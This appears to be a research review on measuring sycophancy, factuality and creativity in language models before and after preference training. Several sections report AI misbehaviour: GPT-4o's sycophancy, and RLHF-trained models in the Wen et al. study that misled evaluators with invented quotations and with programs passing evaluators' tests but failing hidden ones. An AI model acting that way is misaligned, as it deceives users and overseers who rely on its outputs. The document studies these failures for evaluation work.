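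OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version, GG, on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. Comparing HH with GG could at best have shown that HH was worse. Finding out that both were too sycophantic required an absolute measure, such as the share of bad plans that each model endorsed.

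OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

The last change is hard to apply. Lambert notes that models with odd behaviour are common and that it is difficult to say exactly what is wrong with them, so a rule that blocks a release whenever any tester feels uneasy would block many good models. A team can instead test for the behaviour that made the tester uneasy. For example, it might write 200 prompts in which a user proposes a clearly bad idea and count how often the old and new models praise it. That would take a few days, and the margin of error for each model would be at most about 7 percentage points.

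OpenAI later made sycophancy part of the training signal for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. If the same grader supplied both the reward and these measurements, some of the apparent improvement may be due to sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect. Human ratings collected separately would show whether the grader missed any.

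Some users wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored access for paying customers, a subset of whom preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI then announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

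## Measuring factuality before and after preference training

In the planned evaluation of the assistant, people measure factuality by checking claims against sources. This is slow and expensive, so most studies of preference training use cheaper tests. Researchers call many of the resulting scores "factuality", but the tests measure different things. Training can raise one score while lowering another, as it did with InstructGPT.

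### Four kinds of factuality score

Tests of *stored knowledge* use questions with known answers. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, gives four options for each question, while SimpleQA requires a short written answer. *Truthfulness* tests such as TruthfulQA target common misconceptions. *Claim-level* tests split a long response into claims and check each one. *Faithfulness* tests compare a response with a supplied text, so a summary passes if it repeats a mistake in the source and may fail if it corrects the mistake.

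| What the test measures | Examples | How a score can rise without new knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | MMLU, SimpleQA | The model guesses more often, if wrong guesses cost nothing |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | The model hedges where it used to repeat a misconception |
| Accuracy of long answers | FActScore, VeriScore | The model makes fewer and safer claims |
| Faithfulness | Counts of invented details in summaries | The model copies more of the source |

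A single model can score very differently on different tests of factuality. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It correctly answered 3.4% of SimpleQA questions and 41.6% of TruthfulQA questions. On average, web searches supported 35% of the claims in its biographies and 62% of those in its answers to more general requests.

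Factuality scores also depend on how unanswered questions are counted. The model declined 812 of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions and got 34 of the other 188 right, or 18%. After one kind of factuality training, it declined 851 and got 32 of the other 149 right, or 21%. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose even though it gave two fewer correct answers. A user might still prefer the tuned model because it gave 117 wrong answers instead of 154.

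### How a claim-level scorer works

VeriScore, a scorer for long answers, works in four steps:

1. A language model goes through the response sentence by sentence, using the surrounding text for context, and extracts the claims that someone could verify.
2. A program searches the web for each claim and keeps the top results (ten in the setup that Amatya and colleagues used).
3. A language model reads the results and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.
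4. The program turns the counts into scores.

If a response has $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, the scores are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain, so recall, $R_K$, only compares the number of supported claims with a target $K$. Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims per response among the models they are comparing. F1@K is high only if precision and recall both are. With $K = 20$, four invented responses would score as follows:

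| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Solid answer | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Long, less reliable answer | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Long, accurate answer to a different question | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Precision alone would favour the single sentence. F1@20 corrects that, but it gives the same score to the solid answer and the less reliable one, although the first has 10 unsupported claims and the second has 25. The highest F1@20 goes to an irrelevant answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this, in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

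Other scorers handle relevance and evidence differently. FActScore, an earlier method, checks the claims in biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE extended the approach to other subjects and added a step that discards irrelevant claims. VeriScore leaves out this step on the grounds that it also removes claims worth checking.

Amatya and colleagues found that choices like these changed the scores more than any of the training methods they were comparing:

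| Change to the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Discard claims that are irrelevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general requests |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Leave out responses that contain no claims | One model's precision on general requests rises from 10% to 78% |
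| Recalculate $K$ from a different group of models | F1@K moves by more than 10 points for identical responses |

The model in the third row had learned to answer in about one word. Its biographies had the highest precision and the lowest F1@K of any model in the comparison.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while they matched each other on 78%. VeriScore mostly erred by rejecting true claims, which it does whenever the search finds no evidence for them. Where both researchers agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the same rates held for all the biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%.

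Comparing the same model before and after training can still be valid if this bias affects both versions equally. But if training leads the model to include more obscure details, VeriScore may reject more of its true claims and give it a lower score even though it is no less factual. *DeepFact* (2026), which covers long research reports written by AI, reduces this problem by labelling claims as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. This separates false claims from those that nobody could confirm.

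### Factuality tests in use in 2026

The strongest models score near the top of the scale on multiple-choice exams. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 91.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Newer tests of stored knowledge tend to ask for written answers and count abstentions separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes four tests in that report: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, a set of questions with false premises, and ECLeKTic, a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. On ECLeKTic, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly, the lowest share of any model compared, but it answered "Unsure" to 55.2%.

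*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper from the testing company Artificial Analysis, argues that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining and so reinforce overconfidence. The main index of its benchmark, also called AA-Omniscience, therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong.

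The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. An earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B first on this measure, with a rate of 1%. A model that small can only have done this by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer, so the hallucination rate should always appear alongside accuracy.

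Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to measure the factuality of long answers on six sets of prompts: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, FactBench and FACTORY. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher than similar models without reasoning training. Papers that name the same prompt set may have used it differently. For example, *IUQ* (2026) used only 50 of LongFact's 2,280 prompts, each with a matching Wikipedia article, and checked claims against Wikipedia instead of searching Google.

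The software company Vectara tests the faithfulness of models' summaries of more than 7,700 documents. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, points out that Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than most of its peers on this test, with a hallucination rate of 12.0%, but was among the best on AA-Omniscience. Developers of a summarisation tool and a trivia assistant could therefore reasonably rank the same models in opposite orders.

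### What an overall quality score captures

Human evaluators may also miss factual errors. The main study of this problem is *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which appeared at ICLR 2024.

Their first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and others by people. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes-or-no questions about ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, acting outside a chatbot's scope (for example, offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal, bad formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request (which corresponds to unfaithfulness) and self-contradiction.

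Hosking and colleagues then predicted the quality scores from the errors using Lasso regression, a linear model that gives weak predictors a weight of zero. Each weight estimates how much the quality score drops when an output contains that error. Refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four error types had zero weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, and Lasso tends to drop such rare predictors, so people may still care a lot about harmful content, which was one of the four.

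Factual errors may have had a small weight partly because raters didn't notice them. Hosking and colleagues told the people checking for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, but asked the people rating quality only how happy they would be with the response.

To test whether raters can judge one quality at a time, the experiment also showed them some responses written for a different prompt. Swapping the prompt makes a response irrelevant but doesn't change whether its statements are true, and raters were told to judge factuality regardless of the request. Yet they reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the swapped responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and then assume that a bad response has more errors. If so, a factuality question on a rating form will partly measure general quality.

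Overall quality scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error when people checked for errors first than when they only rated quality. A rating form that starts with a list of errors will therefore make overall preferences look more sensitive to errors than they normally are. Crowdworkers also reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, more than in any model's output, though those texts may not have actually contained more.

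### How assertive wording hides errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 outputs from five models, with hidden instructions to write in a particular style. The assertive style asked the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and the cautious one asked it to sound unfamiliar with the topic. Two more styles called for simple or complex language. The researchers checked about 300 of the outputs carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates. After they excluded refusals, the shares of outputs with factual errors were:

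| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs and the most in the cautious ones. But the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers to choose between these two styles would have picked the less accurate one.

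The researchers' percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 50 to 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on assertive outputs is too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers were checking outputs for their own study, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

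The result matters for any comparison of factuality before and after training. If preference training makes a model more assertive without changing its accuracy, crowdworkers will probably report fewer factual errors, and the model will appear to have become more factual.

Missed errors also lower the weight that the first experiment's regression gives to factual errors. Suppose crowdworkers flag 4.3% of outputs when 20.3% contain an error. The estimated weight is about a sixth too small if every flag is correct, and about two-thirds too small if only half are. Factual errors may therefore affect quality scores more than the regression estimates, provided the raters who gave those scores noticed the errors.

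This study is less clear about whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, so training on them could plausibly have that effect. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was also more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the models differ in size, data and developer, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent starting models.

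### Fourteen preference datasets and two scores

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a better-controlled comparison of what training does. They started from one supervised fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, Tulu 2, and trained a separate copy with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. They used MMLU as their test of factuality and TruthfulQA as their test of truthfulness. A selection of the results:

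| Preference data | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 56.6 |
| PRM800k, solutions to mathematical problems | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| HelpSteer | 55.2 | 60.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 54.7 | 65.6 |
| StackExchange, users' votes on answers | 55.7 | 67.4 |
| UltraFeedback, average of ratings on several aspects | 55.3 | 69.3 |

Across all 14 datasets, MMLU scores stayed between 54.7 and 55.7, while TruthfulQA scores ranged from 54.7 to 69.3. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points, and the small changes could mostly be noise. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and a margin of about 3.4 points, which is enough to explain the changes from PRM800k and Chatbot Arena but not the gains from HH-RLHF, StackExchange or UltraFeedback.

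UltraFeedback's gain would be expected from an audit of the dataset, because truthfulness was one of the aspects GPT-4 rated when labelling it. Familiarity with the test questions is unlikely to explain the gain. Ivison and colleagues removed TruthfulQA prompts from the main dataset, and a separate model they trained only on 811 such prompts scored 55.7, slightly below the SFT model.

StackExchange's gain is harder to explain because its labels come from votes, and voters may favor correct answers but also favor clear or popular ones. The gain depended on the amount of data. With about 61,000 pairs instead of 500,000, the StackExchange model's TruthfulQA score dropped to 56.2, no better than the SFT model's. The HH-RLHF model's score dropped from 65.6 to 60.0 when Ivison and colleagues reduced that dataset to the same size. Researchers who test only a small training run could therefore miss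 a side effect that a larger run on the same kind of data would produce.

### Is MMLU a fair test of factuality?

MMLU is useful for comparing models before and after preference training because the model only chooses among four options, so it can't raise its score by hedging, writing more or sounding confident. If training had erased or added a lot of knowledge, MMLU scores would probably have changed. The flat scores support Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that preference training on existing public datasets is not good at teaching models new facts.

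Similar MMLU scores before and after preference training are weak evidence that factuality stayed the same. Writing a biography involves selecting which facts to include, and preference training affects that selection. Raters who like specific details may train the model to include uncertain dates, while raters who punish mistakes may train it to leave them out. Its MMLU score could be the same in both cases. Recognising the right answer in a list is also easier than recalling it, and some MMLU questions, such as those in mathematics, test reasoning more than recall.

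TruthfulQA can't replace a test of factual accuracy in generated biographies, because a model can get much better at avoiding common misconceptions without learning more about the people it describes. Among the models Ivison and colleagues compared, Llama 2 Chat 13B had the highest TruthfulQA score, 88.0, but it scored only 53.2 on MMLU, below the Tulu SFT model.

Although MMLU can fairly test whether preference training changed a model's stored knowledge, it is a poor measure of whether the model's responses are true. A claim-level test would have addressed that question directly, but Ivison and colleagues did not run one on the same 14 models.

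### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human approval and correctness on the same outputs, using two tasks with known answers. For QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. For APPS, a programming test, it had to write a program that would pass hidden tests.

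They trained models with about 7 billion parameters using PPO. On QuALITY, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

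| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing between the two answers. Less effort was not the cause, since evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model.

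The outputs suggest how this happened. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and came with more convincing made-up quotations. Programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the hidden ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often. The training algorithm was the same, which suggests that the difference came from the reward.

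### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog track, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how well these results apply to ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that the training setup had cut the QuALITY passages to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage and couldn't check whether an answer was right, which left sounding persuasive as almost the only way to score higher.

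Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They provided the full passages, had the model reason before answering, and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance.

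Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this and that most developers would treat such truncation as a bug. Their objection seems right when applied to the claim that misleading behaviour emerges from standard practice, since a developer who trains a model to answer questions about a text would normally give it the full text.

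In their replication, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three settings. The rise from 42.9% to 58.5% comes from the task-specific reward model, which also lacked the passages, but they did not retrain it. The flaw was less severe in programming, where the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and they did not rerun that experiment with corrections.

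The original result still stands as a measurement of the evaluators. They were motivated, but they had only three minutes and a passage that would take about 15 minutes to read at a typical speed. They approved most of the wrong answers from the RLHF models, regardless of what made those answers persuasive. The study is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such models.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports findings consistent with those of Wen and colleagues. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On the Marketplace test, the model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Scoring each claim separately would catch some of the unverified claims but would miss the paltering, because each statement is true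 on its own.

### When raters are enough

Raters can judge a response well when everything they need is in front of them and they have time to read it. That covers refusals, repetition, relevance and which response they prefer, and often the faithfulness of a short summary. It can also cover factual errors that most people would recognise. Checking sources is necessary when:

- spotting an error takes knowledge that the raters don't have,
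- the supporting text is too long to read in the time allowed, or
- the tuned model sounds more confident than the reference model.

The last condition is common after preference training and easy to check. A team can ask a separate group to rate how assertive both models' responses are, as Hosking and colleagues did. If the tuned model is clearly more assertive, a drop in the number of errors crowdworkers report is weak evidence of better factuality.

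The models in these experiments are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. This may not make unaided raters more reliable, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be the hardest to notice.

Checking every claim in a long response is rarely the best use of a checker's time. Suppose each response has 25 claims, the accuracy of claims in the same response has a correlation of 0.1, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 60% to 55%. Checking every claim would require about 5,200 claims from 208 responses for each model, while checking five random claims per response would require about 2,100 claims from 430 responses. At three minutes per claim, checking five per response would still take more than 200 hours for the two models together.

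An automatic scorer can check most claims if people review a sample of its decisions. The sample should include both accepted and rejected claims, since VeriScore was much less reliable when it rejected a claim. The team should estimate the scorer's error rates separately for the reference model and the tuned model. Otherwise, a change in writing style that makes claims harder to verify could look like a change in factuality. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims, the abstention rate and scores that account for relevance. Those figures would show whether a tuned model became more precise by getting more facts right or by writing less.

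## Measuring creativity before and after preference training

Two careful readers may never agree on which of two stories is more original, because they can want different things from a story, whereas a good source usually settles a dispute about factuality. Creativity is also easy to confuse with variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked five times for a joke about cars and replied each time with the same pun about a fork in the road. Someone who read one reply might have thought it a decent joke, and would have needed to see all five to notice the repetition.

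Originality and quality are properties of a single response, while diversity is a property of a set of responses. Early work did not always distinguish them. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and defined creativity as syntactic and semantic diversity. In one test, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's continuations fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered. This is good evidence that the chat model's output was less diverse, but a short biography doesn't become more creative when the next one differs from it, and a model that produced random words would have done very well on this test.

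### Why preference labels cover creativity poorly

A rater who prefers a sad, spare story and one who prefers a funny story can both be right. A reward model still has to give each story a single score, and training then favours the majority's choice far more strongly than the raters did. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out how far this goes. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two responses, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing it by

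$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either response. A response that 80% of raters prefer then ends up with a probability of 99.9999%, and one that only 55% prefer ends up with a probability of 88%.

Amplifying the majority preference is useful when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF and note that much of it is probably random noise. With stories, amplifying the majority preference can remove qualities that a large minority of readers like.

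Even raters who agreed about everything could not record diversity in their labels. Write $w(y)$ for the chance that raters prefer response $y$ to a rival model's response, and $d(y,y')$ for how different two responses are. For one prompt, a model's win rate $W$ and its diversity $D$ are

$$W(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y), \qquad D(\pi) = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,d(y,y')$$

The win rate is an average over single responses, so a model maximises it by writing the response with the highest $w$ every time, which reduces its diversity to zero. Training maximises expected reward, which is the same kind of average. A label on one pair can't record that a model should be able to write both stories. In the usual objective, only the KL penalty discourages the model from concentrating on one response, and it can preserve at most the variety the reference model already has.

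### Judging stories that contain no mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognise good writing at all. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of responses (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in eight genres, from poetry to functional documents such as product manuals. It is meant to exclude pairs in which a grammatical or factual error reveals the weaker response.

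Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained expert annotators then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the dataset if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different. The lengths were only loosely matched, however. The preferred English responses varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, which could not happen if the two responses in each pair were nearly the same length.

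| Type of model | Number tested | Mean accuracy | Range over models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| General language models asked to judge | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

The 81.8% is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging style probably requires explicit reasoning, but its results for general-purpose judges don't support this. OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a standard model, got 68.7%. Something else about the best reward model, such as its training data, may explain its score.

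Reward models reach about 95% on the parts of RewardBench where the worse response is unsafe, wrong or off-task. Their much lower scores on clean pairs suggest that they learn mainly to spot errors and have little basis for choosing when there are none. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, so a stricter test would have put errors back into the same stories and scored the same models again. In addition, one of the four standard reward models, Nvidia's AceMath-7B, was built for mathematics. RM-Mistral-7B, a more general model, got 62.6% of the English pairs right, well above chance on 1,200 pairs.

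If a reward model barely distinguishes creative stories from competent ones, training will change creativity only as a side effect of rewarding other qualities, such as length or familiar phrasing.

Accuracy varied widely between genres, but some of the most striking scores come from very few pairs. AceMath-7B picked the better Chinese poem 18.2% of the time, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B did so 81.8% of the time. These scores match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and nearly every other Chinese poetry score is also a multiple of one-eleventh, so the genre probably had only 11 pairs. A model that guessed would score this low or this high about 7% of the time, so if all 21 models guessed, one or two would do so by luck.

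The differences in larger genres are harder to dismiss. Fiction covers 15 of the dataset's 51 categories, and accuracy on English fiction ranged from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 90% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. This range excludes AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. Both scored lower, but the two models' English results are identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

### What happened to stories in Olmo 3

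Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured what training does to the writing itself. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. It has three lineages that go back to the same base model:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
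- **Instruct** started from Think's SFT checkpoint and went through the same kinds of stages, but with broader data from several sources and without the reasoning traces.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks.

For each of 500 story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per model and removed any reasoning before scoring them. Their metrics moved in opposite directions:

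| Metric | What it measures | Base model | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) | Variety of word sequences, corrected for length | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| SBERT distance | Average difference in meaning between two responses | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of distinct responses out of 16 | 6.9 | about 2.6 |

The stories' wording became more varied while their content became more alike. Measuring vocabulary alone would have shown diversity more than tripling. The study also used a classifier to check whether responses contradicted one another, and every model's score stayed on the contradictory side of neutral. That probably means little for fiction, since two stories can contradict each other just by giving the hero a different name.

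The Vendi Score starts from the table of similarities between the 16 responses. Dividing the table by 16 and taking its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Sixteen identical stories score 1, two unrelated groups of eight identical stories score 2, and sixteen unrelated stories score 16. Sixteen different stories would score about 2.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, which is the average that the table implies for Think. A score of 2.6 therefore doesn't mean that a model knows two or three plots.

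The diversity of Instruct's stories fell to about the same level as Think's. Yet the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred both models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept roughly all of the base model's diversity on these prompts and won about half of its comparisons.

Think and Instruct have by far the highest win rates, and they are the better choice for a user who wants one story. But the win rates don't measure how much a model's stories resemble each other, because the judge compared two stories at a time and never saw the winner alongside the model's other 15. If 30 students send the same prompt to one of these models, their teacher will notice the similarity.

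RL-Zero's tie is consistent with training having barely affected its story writing. None of its rewards targeted creative writing, and its stories became neither better nor more alike. This doesn't show that a model can improve its stories while keeping their variety. It also doesn't show that the missing reward was the reason, because RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO too.

Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless. Base models often wander off the prompt, and incoherent stories can raise diversity scores based on embeddings. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could measure diversity among the correct responses alone. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Stories have no answer key, so it is unknown how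 much of their lost diversity was useful.

### A preference for familiar text

One explanation for the narrowing is that raters like familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to prefer things they have met before and things that are easy to process. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a prediction about training. They assume that the reward adds a bonus for wording that the reference model finds likely:

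$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. In the optimal policy's weight $e^{r/\beta}$, the bonus becomes $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the power $\alpha/\beta$, so the result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

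If several stories are equally good, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1, which makes likely stories more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose the reference model opens a story in one of three equally good ways:

| $\gamma$ | Opening A | Opening B | Opening C | Chance that two stories share an opening |
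|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 85% |

No rater disliked opening C. It nearly disappears because it was already the least common and a small bonus for familiarity broke the tie.

Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more predictable response was rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 59% chance of being preferred. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time, though GPT-4 labeled one of those datasets.

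It is tempting to put $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$ into the formula and conclude that $\gamma$ is 6.7. But Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the log-probability *per token*, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of $T$ tokens, the matching exponent is

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{T\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, that gives about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token story. A smaller $\beta$ would make the effect stronger, but a bias of the measured size looks too weak to explain most of the narrowing in long stories.

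The estimate may also be too high. Two equally correct responses can differ in quality, and clear, coherent prose tends to be both more helpful and more predictable, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

### Variety that a plain prompt doesn't show

A model that repeats itself may still be able to write other things. "Verbalized Sampling", by Zhang and colleagues, tests a method in which the user asks a model for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The researchers tried it on poems at each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, measuring diversity as one minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with an ordinary request and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

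Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore the lost diversity on their own, but the change they tested was switching off Think's reasoning, which barely affected diversity. The Tulu result suggests that changing the request can restore a good part of it. Quality sometimes fell as variety increased. With the standard form of the method, the quality score fell from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1's poems but rose from 60.6 to 69.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

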